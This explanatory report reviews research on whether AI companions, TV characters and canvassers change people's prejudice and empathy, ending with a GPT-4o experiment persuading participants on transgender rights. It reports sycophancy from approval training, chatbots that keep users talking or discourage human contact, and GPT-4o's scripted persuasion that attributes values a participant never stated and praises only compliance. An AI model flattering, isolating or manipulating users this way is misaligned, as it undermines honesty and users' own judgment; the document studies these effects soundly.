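# AI companions and how users feel about other people: evidence on prejudice, empathy and manipulation

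## What is being influenced, and how a chatbot could do it

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses repeatedly as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not a company sells it as one. Users talk to these chatbots about the people in their lives and about groups they know mostly from the news. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have begun to test whether such conversations change how users feel about those people. Most of their experiments use short conversations in online surveys, whereas people may talk to a companion for months or years.

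Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that her sister has again failed to call their mother. The companion might reply that this fits a pattern of selfishness and that nobody would blame the woman for keeping her distance. Or it might say that the neglect sounds painful, then ask how her sister's week has been and whether the two of them ever agreed who would call. Both replies are kind to the woman, but the first probably leaves her liking her sister less. Similarly, if a man complains that immigrants have taken over his street, the companion could supply further grievances or ask which of his new neighbours he has met.

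Users describe chatbots both validating their feelings about conflicts and helping them get along with other people. In written answers to the survey for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national US study from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, one person described taking arguments with a boyfriend to ChatGPT and never to friends, and wrote, "The AI validates my feelings with reasoning." Another reported telling a chatbot mostly negative things about the people around them and getting advice on how to get along with those people better.

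### How many people use AI companions

Estimates of AI companion use depend on the definition. The Imagining the Digital Future Center estimated in May 2026 that 27% of US adult internet users were companion users. It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of this group had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to one when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. The last two figures are roughly 5% and 2% of all US adult internet users. About 31% of the group considered their chatbot a friend.

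ChatGPT was by far the most common choice in that survey, used by 83% of the group, while 8% had used Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, reserve the term "AI companion" for apps designed for emotional engagement, some of which have tens of millions of users. But they note that people sometimes form relationships with ordinary assistants without meaning to, while getting work done. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app marketed for companionship, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as a confidant. This overlap is a good reason to define a companion by how people use it rather than by its label.

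The shares are higher among young people. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions, but it counted ChatGPT and Claude as well as the specialised apps, according to Axios's *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly half of US children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion of some kind, though many probably only wanted help with homework.

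Personal conversations make up a much smaller share of use when researchers count messages instead of surveying users. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Chatterji and colleagues of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. This is compatible with the higher survey figures, because someone who asks about a quarrel once a month counts fully in a survey but adds very few messages to the total. Strong attachment is rarer still. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of it, which would be about a million people out of some 700 million.

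### Groups, empathy and particular people

"How users feel about other people" covers at least three things that researchers measure separately. Prejudice is a negative attitude to people because of the group they belong to. Psychologists use "ingroup" for a group a person identifies with and "outgroup" for one the person does not belong to. Empathy means sharing another person's feelings or understanding them, and studies differ on which of the two they measure. The man in the example might come to understand why his neighbours keep to themselves without liking them any more. The third is feelings about a particular person, such as a sister, partner or friend. Companions have plenty of opportunity to influence these feelings, because 53% of the companion users in the Elon survey said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with people.

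In an experiment with a football league in Iraq, some of these targets changed while others barely did. The textbook chapter *Intergroup Contact Theory*, by Müller, Ninković and colleagues, describes the experiment, which the political scientist Salma Mousa ran in Qaraqosh, a Christian town whose people had fled the armed group ISIS and later returned. Mousa added three Muslim players to each of a randomly chosen half of the Christian amateur teams and kept the rest all-Christian. When the eight-week season ended, the players chose someone from an opposing team for a sportsmanship award, and having Muslim teammates raised the share of Christians who picked a Muslim by over 15 percentage points. About a third of the mixed teams were still meeting to play long after the season. Yet Christians with Muslim teammates were no more likely than the other Christians to say they would eat at a restaurant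 in a nearby, mostly Muslim city, and their trust in Muslim strangers hardly changed.

A chatbot that makes a user feel warmer towards one Muslim colleague may likewise not change the user's view of Muslims in general. Sometimes the effect does extend to the group. Pettigrew (1998), in a review also called *Intergroup Contact Theory*, cites work by Batson and colleagues in which empathy for one member of a stigmatised group, such as a homeless man or a convicted murderer, improved attitudes to the whole group. But a study has to measure attitudes to both the individual and the group to show that both changed.

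### Contact, in person and at a distance

Much of the research on chatbots and prejudice builds on the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* in 1954. In Allport's words, as Tufts University's *Intergroup contact* quotes them, prejudice may yield to "equal status contact between majority and minority groups in the pursuit of common goals". Allport never held that contact works by itself. The hypothesis names four conditions:

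- The groups have equal status within the situation, whatever their standing outside it.
- They share a goal, as the members of a mixed sports team do.
- They cooperate to reach it, without competition between the groups.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact. In Qaraqosh, church officials endorsed the league.

Pettigrew cites an early study from Alabama in which all four of Allport's conditions were missing. White students from the North grew more prejudiced against Black people with each year they spent in the South. But most later studies found some benefit from contact even where a condition was absent. Pettigrew concluded that writers had often confused helpful conditions with essential ones.

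Allport had also said when contact would work but not how. Pettigrew proposed four processes. People learn about the outgroup; they behave differently towards its members and then adjust their attitudes to match; they form emotional ties as anxiety falls and empathy grows; and they reconsider their own group. Repeated contact helps several of these processes. In Muzafer Sherif's Robbers Cave study, a field experiment on rival groups, the first meetings had little effect, and relations improved only gradually over repeated ones. If the same holds for chatbots, a ten-minute experiment could understate the effect of months of use.

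Mediated contact means meeting members of another group through media rather than face to face. *Mediated Contact*, an encyclopedia article, groups the ways it can work into liking, identifying and learning. The article ranks its effects below those of meeting in person but notes that many people know other groups mainly through media. In parasocial contact, viewers form a one-sided bond with a character or performer from another group. For example, a straight man might follow a gay character through five seasons of a drama and come to think of him almost as a friend. In vicarious contact, viewers watch a member of their own group interact with someone from another group, as when a Protestant teenager in Belfast sees a film about a Protestant boy who befriends a Catholic.

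In synthetic contact, the newest form, the user talks to an AI that presents itself as a member of another group. For instance, a Democrat might chat with a bot that speaks as a Republican. Hermann, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025), in *Reducing prejudice with counter-stereotypical AI*, proposed synthetic contact as a way to reduce prejudice, but warned that current AI systems often reinforce prejudices or avoid the subject.

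Contact theory fits only part of what companions do, though. The chatbot that hears about the sister acts more like a friend commenting on someone absent. It isn't posing as a member of any outgroup, and Allport's conditions barely apply to it.

### What a companion adds to a television character

Unlike a character in a drama, who plays the same scene to every viewer, a companion can respond to what each user says. It can take up the user's example, answer an objection the user has just raised, or ask a question. Many companions also draw on earlier conversations. Replika stores parts of them, so a complaint about a sister in March can affect its reply to a new complaint in June. Companions also adapt to their users, partly because users make them do so. In the Elon survey, 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality.

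The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues studied also valued chatbots for being always available and endlessly tolerant, which no human friend can be. A friend who hears the same grievance for the tenth time may change the subject, or take the other person's side for once. A chatbot has no such limit unless its developers build one in.

### Where the influence comes from

Sometimes a person instructs the chatbot to shift users' attitudes in a chosen direction. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to hold individual text conversations with US participants about transgender rights, tailored to each participant's moral outlook. Someone else could instruct a chatbot to shift attitudes in the opposite direction.

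A chatbot can also influence users without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that take their side. This can push a model towards sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's views and actions whether or not this is warranted. The woman's companion could therefore criticise her sister as a by-product of being trained to please users. In the Elon survey, 35% of users said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

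A chatbot company that relies on subscriptions or advertising also has a commercial interest in users returning, and users' friends compete for the same time. In the same survey, 27% said their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 6% said it at times discourages them from talking with other people. These impressions cannot establish what any company intended. But companies do respond to users' attachment. Manoli and colleagues note that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users' complaints led to its temporary return and to efforts to make its successor "warmer and friendlier". This example doesn't show whether a warmer chatbot changes how its users feel about other people.

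Approval training and commercial interest often encourage the same behavior, and a reader cannot tell from one flattering reply which of them produced it. If the flattery is an accident of training, better data might fix it, but a company that profits from flattery has a reason to keep it.

Most experiments use brief conversations to test either the effect of an instruction given to the chatbot or the side effect of its pleasing users. Commercial influence is harder to study because it requires weeks of observation or a company's own records. Bengio and colleagues list limited access to interaction data and the scarcity of long-term research among the main gaps in the evidence.

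### How experiments measure a change in feeling

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) illustrates the usual method. The researchers randomly assigned 679 Democrats to three groups. One group talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that represented a Republican, another debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot that had no political identity, and the third played the video game Space Invaders. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so a difference afterwards probably comes from the conversation and not from the sort of person who seeks one out. The last two groups are control groups, which show what ratings look like without the treatment. The cats-versus-dogs group also showed that chatting with an AI was not enough by itself to reduce animosity.

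All participants then rated Republicans on a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had talked with the artificial Republican gave an average of 29.2, and those who had debated cats and dogs gave 17.0. To compare results across studies that use different scales, researchers convert such a gap into an effect size, d, by dividing it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter around their average. The standard deviations were 22.3 and 19.8, or about 21.1 when combined:

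d = (29.2 − 17.0) / 21.1 ≈ 0.58

By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People can still feel cold towards a group after a medium effect, as these Democrats did towards Republicans, at 29 degrees.

The researchers also preregistered the study, filing their plan before they collected the data. Preregistration keeps researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Müller and colleagues compare three reviews of contact research that suggest how much this can matter. Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies in 2006 and found an average effect of about 0.43, but only 5% of those studies were true experiments, and in the rest less prejudiced people may have sought out more contact. In 2019 Elizabeth Paluck and colleagues included only experiments with random assignment, 27 in all, and still found an average of about 0.39.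 In 2025 the economist Matt Lowe included only preregistered randomised experiments, and the average fell to about 0.1. An effect of that size would be about two degrees on the thermometer in the Republican experiment.

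## Television and radio characters and attitudes to other groups

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl wrote that radio, television and films give "the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer", and called this one-sided exchange parasocial interaction. In *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis* (2005), Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes combined the idea with Allport's hypothesis that contact between groups can reduce prejudice. They argued that viewers judge characters much as they judge people they meet, so a likeable character from another group might reduce prejudice as a likeable colleague would.

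Some of Allport's conditions make little sense for television viewers, who share no task with the people on the screen. Schiappa and colleagues replaced these conditions with others. Viewers should see members of the group repeatedly, and the characters should be likeable, different from one another and clearly identifiable as members.

### Liking a character and learning about a group

They tested the hypothesis on American university students. In the first study, 174 students on a television course watched ten episodes of *Six Feet Under*, a drama about a family of undertakers, over five weeks and did not discuss it in class. Two of the main characters are gay: David, a deferential funeral director who is only gradually coming out, and Keith, an assertive police officer. Before the first episode, 74 randomly chosen students answered questions about gay men, and all the students answered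 them after the last. Among students new to the series, the average score rose from 19.1 to 21.4 on a scale from 5 to 35, where higher scores mean less prejudice. Attitudes to lesbians hardly changed. The study had no control group, so something else during those five weeks could have caused the rise.

In the second study, the researchers dealt with this problem by randomly assigning 160 students either to watch three episodes of *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*, a reality show in which five gay men make over a straight man's clothes and home, or to answer the questions before watching anything. Half of the students had also answered the questions at least two weeks earlier, so the researchers could check whether doing so changed their later answers. Among students who answered only once, viewers scored 55.9 on a scale from 10 to 70 and the control group scored 48.7, an effect size of about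 0.53.

The viewers' beliefs about gay men changed too. Students rated how well 30 traits, such as "assertive", "compassionate" and "reliable", described gay men in general. Viewers' ratings shifted by a total of 30.5 points out of a possible 180, and the control group's by 8.4. Those whose beliefs shifted most tended to lose the most prejudice. However, the researchers added up changes in either direction, so the total cannot show whether viewers' beliefs became more accurate or just different.

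In the third study, the researchers again randomly assigned 61 students either to watch an 80-minute stand-up show by Eddie Izzard, who performed in women's clothes, or to hear a lecture on public speaking. Scores for attitudes to "male transvestites", the study's term, rose from 41.5 to 47.5 among those who watched Izzard and went from 43.3 to 42.9 in the lecture group.

Schiappa and colleagues proposed that viewers come to like a character and also learn that the group doesn't match the stereotype. The evidence for learning is fairly consistent, since changes in belief correlated with changes in prejudice in both experiments that measured them. The evidence for liking is less consistent. Students who liked Izzard more had warmer attitudes to transvestites afterwards, but their attitudes had not changed more than other students' had. They may have been less prejudiced from the start, and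 so readier to like Izzard. In the first study, students who liked Keith were less prejudiced, but there was no clear link for David. Liking the cast was associated with a larger change in attitudes only for *Queer Eye*, where the correlation was about 0.3.

A newer experiment also linked liking people on screen to better attitudes to their group, but its results for learning about them were mixed. In *Tidying Up Attitudes, Queer Eye Style*, 241 people watched either the 2018 revival of *Queer Eye* or a series in which Marie Kondo, a Japanese tidying consultant, helps people sort out their homes. Liking the *Queer Eye* cast statistically accounted for better attitudes to gay men, and liking Kondo accounted for less negative attitudes to Asian women. But viewers who felt they had got to know Kondo tended to hold both more positive and more negative attitudes to Asian women.

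Schiappa (2023) lists vicarious contact as a third mechanism. Straight viewers of *Queer Eye* experience it when they watch straight men welcome the cast into their homes.

### Portrayals that raise prejudice

Banas, Bessarabova and Massey (2020), in *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice*, pooled 79 cases with 21,857 participants in all. Positive portrayals went with lower prejudice, at an average correlation of r = −0.23. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and the minus sign here means that more contact goes with less prejudice. Leaving the sign aside, and assuming two groups of equal size, r converts to d like this:

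d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = (2 × 0.23) / √(1 − 0.23²) ≈ 0.47

A correlation of 0.23 is close to a medium effect. It would be about ten degrees on the feeling thermometer used in the experiment with the artificial Republican. Squaring the correlation (0.23² ≈ 0.05) shows that about 5% of the variation in prejudice is associated with the contact. The other 95% is associated with upbringing, politics, personal experience and other influences on prejudice, as well as measurement error. The result can therefore seem respectable or trivial depending on which figure a writer reports.

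Negative portrayals raised prejudice (r = 0.31, equivalent to a d of about 0.65, or about 10% of the variation). Banas and colleagues found no significant difference in strength between the effects of positive and negative portrayals. The negative effect looks stronger, but the margins of error overlap. *Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities* (2026), a later review of 155 articles with about 350,000 respondents, found weak relationships overall but larger ones for negative portrayals. Similarly, *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, by Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, found that bad in-person encounters outweigh good ones, especially when people can avoid further contact. Until recently, western television programmes showed sexual and ethnic minorities rarely and mostly in a negative light, according to the literature review *Can TV shows promote acceptance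 of sexual and ethnic minorities?*

Banas and colleagues also identified two intermediate steps, anxiety about dealing with the outgroup and empathy with its members. A positive portrayal can make a viewer less nervous about meeting a Muslim neighbour, for example, and readier to share that neighbour's feelings, while a negative portrayal can increase anxiety and reduce empathy.

Longer exposure made no detectable difference to the size of the effects, as it should have if repetition mattered as much for viewers as it did for the boys at Robbers Cave. The 2026 review also found no significant relationship between attitudes and how much media people consume overall. These results give little support to the suggestion in *Characterising the Influence of Parasocial Experience on the Media Figures' Audiences*, a recent review, that algorithmic feeds strengthen parasocial effects by repeatedly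 showing people the same figures. But hours of viewing are a poor measure of contact, because a person can watch television all evening without seeing anyone from the outgroup. *I Saw You in the News* counted news coverage of individual members of two outgroups and matched it to a representative survey that questioned the same people repeatedly. More coverage improved attitudes, and the amount of coverage mattered more than its tone.

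### Norms and private beliefs in Rwanda

In the early 1990s the Rwandan radio station RTLM broadcast anti-Tutsi jokes and commentary, and it encouraged violence during the genocide of 1994. An international tribunal later convicted its founders of crimes of genocide. Ten years after the genocide, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera meant to promote reconciliation. Its two fictional communities, which stand for Hutu and Tutsi, fall out over scarce land and government favours, and one attacks the other. The script could not mention ethnicity without risking censorship. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace.

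Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the drama *Musekeweya* on 480 adults in 12 communities. She paired similar communities and randomly chose one of each pair to hear it, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group, who sat together over drinks, as Rwandans often do when listening to the radio. About 69% of these listeners said that at least one relative had died in the killings of 1994.

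The drama did little to change what listeners believed. Its characters taught that mass violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it and that marriage between groups helps keep the peace, but listeners were no more likely than the health groups to agree. They were also less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma. Paluck suggests that listeners resisted lessons that clashed with their own memories, such as one participant's memory that the violence had come "like a sudden rain".

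Listeners' perceptions of social norms, meaning their ideas of how people behave or ought to behave, did change. Paluck estimated that a year of the drama would reduce a person's chance of telling their children to marry within the group from 50% to roughly 40%, if they started at 50%. Listeners were also more inclined to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences. They expressed slightly more empathy with prisoners, genocide survivors, poor people and political leaders, scoring 3.52 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.41 in the health groups.

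Paluck tested behaviour at the farewell party by giving each community a portable stereo with cassettes of the drama. Two researchers at the back of the room noted how people discussed sharing it. In the health groups, someone usually proposed handing it to the local authority, and the rest agreed. The researchers recorded one dissenting opinion and one remark about the group's ability to cooperate across those six communities, compared with seven of each across the six that had heard *Musekeweya*.

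Paluck concluded that campaigns to change prejudiced behaviour may work better if they target norms rather than personal beliefs. Her questionnaire does not always separate the two clearly. For example, she counted "It is naive to trust" as a statement about norms, but someone could agree with it as a private belief. The arguments over the stereo are less open to this doubt, because people were not answering a questionnaire at the time.

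### From one footballer to Muslims in general

Mousa, who ran the experiment with football teams in Iraq, later worked on a study of whether fans' fondness for one player could improve their view of Muslims in general. That study, *Can Exposure to Celebrities Reduce Prejudice?* (Alrababa'h, Marble and colleagues, 2021), looked at what happened after Liverpool F.C. signed the Egyptian striker Mohamed Salah in June 2017. Salah scored often and knelt in Muslim prayer after his goals. Fans sang that if he scored a few more, they would become Muslims too.

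The researchers obtained monthly hate crime figures from 25 English police forces. To estimate what the rate in Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, would have been without Salah, they found patterns in other forces' figures that had predicted Merseyside's before he came, and projected these forward. The actual rate was 16% lower than the projection. To see how often such a gap would arise by chance, they repeated the analysis for 23 other forces, as if Salah had arrived there instead. None had a larger fall, but one had a rise that was larger than Merseyside's fall. The probability of a result this extreme is therefore 1 in 24, or 0.042, counting only falls, and 2 in 24, or 0.083, counting changes in either direction. Only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

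A correction to the paper makes this result harder to interpret. Alrababa'h and colleagues originally wrote that about 39% of hate crimes targeted Muslims, but the correct figure is 4% to 11%. If that range holds for Merseyside, ending every recorded anti-Muslim attack would have reduced hate crime there by at most 11%. The reported fall was larger, so either other kinds of hate crime fell too, or police had recorded many anti-Muslim attacks as purely racial, which Alrababa'h and colleagues note sometimes happens. Something other than Salah may also have reduced hate crime in the area, although no other type of crime fell as much.

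Their second source was about 15 million tweets by 60,000 British followers of Liverpool and five other clubs. About 44,000 of the tweets mentioned Muslims or Islam, and the researchers trained a program to identify the hostile ones. After Salah's arrival, 3.8% of the Liverpool fans' tweets about Muslims or Islam were anti-Muslim, compared with an expected 7.3%. Tweets reflect attitudes to Muslims more directly than total hate crime does, but the measurement is rough. The program's average accuracy across hostile and other tweets was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. With only five other clubs for comparison, Liverpool would have the most extreme result by chance one time in six.

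Neither source shows that fans drew conclusions about Muslims from Salah. To test whether they did, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 8,060 people, nearly all of them Liverpool fans. Some saw a photograph of Salah at prayer and read about his fasting and his daughter, whom he named after Mecca. They were about 5 percentage points more likely than the control group to say Islam is compatible with British values, which 18% of that group said. They were not significantly more likely to feel they had much in common with British Muslims, and their views on immigrants did not change. These fans already knew Salah, so the experiment tested the effect of reminding them of his religion, not of getting to know him.

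Salah's teammate Sadio Mané, a Senegalese Muslim who had joined a year earlier, provides a partial check on the Salah findings. Alrababa'h and colleagues found a similar drop in anti-Muslim tweets after Mané arrived, but no change in hate crimes. They suggest that only keen fans knew much about Mané, who got less press coverage and whose religion was less conspicuous.

The effect may also depend on winning. Mesut Özil, a German footballer of Turkish descent, complained, "I am a German when we win and an immigrant when we lose". UCLA's *Beyond Salah* describes the Salah researchers' plan to study thousands of players in seven European countries, partly to find out whether hostility returns when Muslim players stop scoring.

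### Lasting effects, willing viewers and missing studies

Schiappa and colleagues measured attitudes soon after the viewing ended and left open whether the changes would last. The field studies covered longer periods, but Rwandan listeners heard new episodes throughout the year and Salah kept playing, so neither study shows whether the effects last once the exposure stops.

*Parasocial relationships on YouTube reduce prejudice towards mental health issues* (2022), an experiment with a follow-up, shows how easy it is to misread such data. Its 320 participants watched videos by YouTube creators. Most saw a woman describe living with borderline personality disorder, but the control group did not. On a seven-point scale of prejudice against people with the disorder, those who saw her scored about 2.55 afterwards and the control group 2.76. The groups did not differ in unconscious associations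 or willingness to volunteer. The researchers also tried to build a bond by first showing her viewers a nine-minute video in which she answered personal questions, but this did not help.

A week later, 147 people answered the questions again. The viewers' scores had not gone back up, which the researchers took as a tentative sign that the effect had lasted. But the control group's average had fallen to 2.15, almost as low as the two viewer groups' averages of 2.09 and 2.12. Perhaps the people who replied were unusual, or answering the questions a second time changed everyone's answers.

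Self-selection is a problem mainly for surveys. People who are already tolerant may choose programmes with gay characters, so the programmes may not have changed their attitudes. *Mediated Contact with LGBTQ Characters* (2024), a survey of 247 US residents, found that prejudice was related to viewers' wish to resemble an LGBTQ character, but less prejudiced people may form that wish more readily. Random assignment rules out this explanation for the *Queer Eye*, Izzard and Rwanda results. Banas and colleagues found larger effects in experiments than in surveys, whereas self-selection alone would produce the opposite pattern.

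The larger effects in experiments may partly reflect their artificial conditions. Experimenters choose the programme, make sure that people watch it and often ask about attitudes straight away. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. A student who watches Izzard and then receives a questionnaire about men in women's clothes can easily guess the purpose. Paluck gives a good reason to doubt that a demand effect explains her results in Rwanda. Listeners who merely wanted to please would have endorsed the drama's lessons about violence as well as its norms, and they did not.

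Some studies that found no effect may also be missing from the literature. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, cites a review of 418 prejudice-reduction experiments in which smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies get published mostly when they succeed. The Izzard study was small, with 61 students. Two of the newer experiments were preregistered, and their effects were modest. The YouTube videos had an effect of about 0.3 immediately afterwards, and the text about Salah's faith shifted a combined measure of tolerance by 0.08 standard deviations. Both are below the average of 0.47, though reading a paragraph about a familiar player is a much weaker treatment than watching hours of television.

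### A character that answers back

Learning seems the easiest of these mechanisms to transfer to a chatbot. The producers of *Queer Eye* decided what its viewers would learn about gay men, whereas a companion's user partly decides what to learn. The man who complains about his new neighbours could ask a companion why they fast during Ramadan, or how to greet them without causing offence, which might also make him less anxious about talking to them. But he could just as easily ask only for facts that support his complaint.

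Empathy could carry over too, since it doesn't require pictures or actors. *How to design mediated contact against anti-immigrant prejudice* (Alizadeh Afrouzi, 2024) found that most experiments in this area use stories meant to arouse empathy, and that most of the materials are written texts. A chatbot can write such a story and fit it to the user's own life, but it can often also write one about a dishonest immigrant if the user asks.

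Fans' affection for Salah could spread to other Muslims only because they knew he was Muslim. Users also grow fond of their companions, but an ordinary companion does not present itself as a member of any such group, so there is no group for the affection to spread to. Fondness could instead make users readier to accept what the companion tells them about other people. The 2026 review gives a reason to doubt this. The tone of a portrayal was related to majority attitudes when the portrayal came from members of the minority, but not when it came from the majority. Nobody knows whether users would place a chatbot with the minority or the majority.

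Norms may be the hardest part to carry over from radio drama to AI companions. Paluck's listeners heard the drama together, shouted encouragement to the young couple and discussed each episode afterwards, so they learned what their neighbours approved of as well as what the characters did. People usually talk to a companion alone. It can tell a user that most people accept marriages between ethnic groups, but the user doesn't see any neighbours agree. It can also tell the woman with the neglectful sister that nobody would blame her for keeping her distance, even though nobody else has heard the story.

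## A chatbot that argues for transgender rights

Several teams trying to reduce prejudice with a chatbot modelled it on deep canvassing, in which canvassers go door to door and spend much of each conversation asking voters about their own lives and listening without judgement. An early study of canvassing for same-sex marriage reported large, lasting effects, but one of its two authors had made up the data. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who helped expose the fraud, then ran their own experiment, according to the blog post *gay persuasion update* (2016).

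### Ten minutes at the door

*Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) reports that experiment. It took place in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people and local campaigners feared a backlash. The 56 canvassers knocked unannounced and talked for about ten minutes, in roughly this order:

1. They told the voter that the new law might come to a public vote and asked for the voter's opinion.
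2. They showed a video with arguments on both sides and explained the word "transgender". Canvassers who were transgender said so.
3. They asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different.
4. They encouraged the voter to see a likeness between that experience and the experiences of transgender people.
5. They asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and how.

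If a retired waiter remembers colleagues laughing at his accent, the canvasser might ask how that felt, and then whether a transgender waitress might feel something similar at work. Psychologists call this analogic perspective-taking, because the listener uses a memory of his own to imagine someone else's situation.

Broockman and Kalla randomly assigned 1,825 voters to either this conversation or a placebo conversation about recycling. Only 501 people came to the door, and people who open the door to strangers may be unusual, so the placebo gave the researchers a control group who had opened it too. They surveyed the voters three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. The surveys looked like general opinion polls, with dozens of unrelated questions, and the researchers found no sign that anyone connected them with the canvassers.

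Voters who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on the feeling thermometer than the recycling group did. By comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The treated group was still more accepting after three months. Canvassers who were not transgender also made voters more accepting, so contact with a transgender person cannot fully explain the effect.

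The first two surveys showed no difference between the groups in support for the law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question and registered this change before the third survey. The treated group then scored 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale. Support fell in both groups when they watched a television advertisement attacking such laws, but the gap between them remained.

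Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three experiments with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. The effect size was 0.08 for attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, and 0.08 and 0.04 in the two experiments on attitudes to transgender people. These averages include voters who came to the door and then refused to talk. In the immigration experiment, about 70% completed the conversation. Even if the whole effect came from them, their average effect would be only about 0.08 / 0.70 ≈ 0.11. The effect in that experiment did, however, last at least four months, through an election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about migrants.

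### Stories and arguments

The immigration experiment also compared two versions of the conversation. In the full version, canvassers talked about immigrants they knew or about their own immigration and asked voters to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. The short version left out these stories but kept the arguments and the corrections of common misconceptions. Only the full version had a detectable effect.

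Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that people defend their self-image. An argument implies that the listener is wrong, and it is easy to answer. Someone who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs. A story about one immigrant's first winter in Tennessee doesn't imply that the listener is wrong, so there is less to rebut. It is also less embarrassing for voters to change their views if the canvasser hasn't criticised them. But the full conversations lasted 11 minutes on average and the short ones 5, so some of the difference could come from the extra time and attention.

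The story doesn't have to be the canvasser's own. In one of the experiments on prejudice against transgender people, some canvassers only showed and discussed a video of a woman they had never met, who described a restaurant manager trying to force her to use the men's toilet. This also reduced prejudice, as did conversations by telephone. If neither the canvasser's own story nor meeting in person is essential, a chatbot might have a similar effect.

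### Six exchanges with GPT-4o

In November 2024, Crabtree and colleagues tested a chatbot that argues for transgender rights. They randomly assigned 2,877 US adults, recruited through an online survey company, to either a conversation with GPT-4o (1,430 people) or no conversation (1,447). Everyone first rated their warmth towards transgender people and filled in a questionnaire about moral values.

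The questionnaire comes from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American progressives tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives often give more weight to the other three. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". The researchers wanted GPT-4o to use the answers for moral matching, which means presenting a position in terms of values the listener already holds. The model also had the participant's thermometer rating, views on transgender rights and self-rated knowledge of the subject, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of AI-Powered Personalized Persuasion on Support for Transgender Rights*, a poster by Bosley, Crabtree and colleagues describing the plan.

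The researchers instructed GPT-4o to act as an expert persuader and increase support for transgender rights. They told it to ask for the participant's opinion, affirm the values behind it, argue from those values and then suggest some action. If the participant disagreed, it was to avoid a quarrel and look for common ground. An earlier version of the paper, *Can AI Reduce Prejudice at Scale?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2024), adds that the software paused before each reply to imitate human typing.

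One participant began by saying they did not "recognize people who see themselves as trans" but could live with them. When GPT-4o asked whether they knew any transgender people, the participant said they knew a few and had become less uncomfortable with them over time. GPT-4o then called compassion for people who suffer "a crucial virtue you hold", although the participant had not mentioned compassion in the conversation. The phrase closely follows a statement in the questionnaire, "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue".

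GPT-4o then moved in small steps. It asked whether transgender people deserve the same respect and fairness as everyone else, and the participant agreed. It presented access to bathrooms that match a person's gender identity as an example of fairness, and the participant agreed that such policies "should be approved so that we can all live peacefully". Many people would accept the general principle but dispute this policy. Finally, GPT-4o asked about contacting lawmakers or joining an advocacy group. When the participant agreed again, it called their willingness to support these policies "truly commendable". It gave this praise only after the participant had moved in the intended direction.

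In another sample exchange, GPT-4o argued for the same conclusion as in the first, but appealed to purity. A former manager said they would not hire a transgender person and believed in "traditional values and natural roles". GPT-4o agreed that respect and human dignity are traditional values. It added that many cultures had given people outside the two usual genders special roles as healers or spiritual guides, and that some see them as part of a divine order.

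### Results straight away and a week later

Immediately after the conversation, participants who had talked to GPT-4o were 3.9 to 5.2 points warmer towards transgender people than the control group, depending on the statistical method. Their agreement with statements supporting transgender rights was 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations higher. Their intentions to act, such as by signing a petition or raising the subject with friends, were 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations higher.

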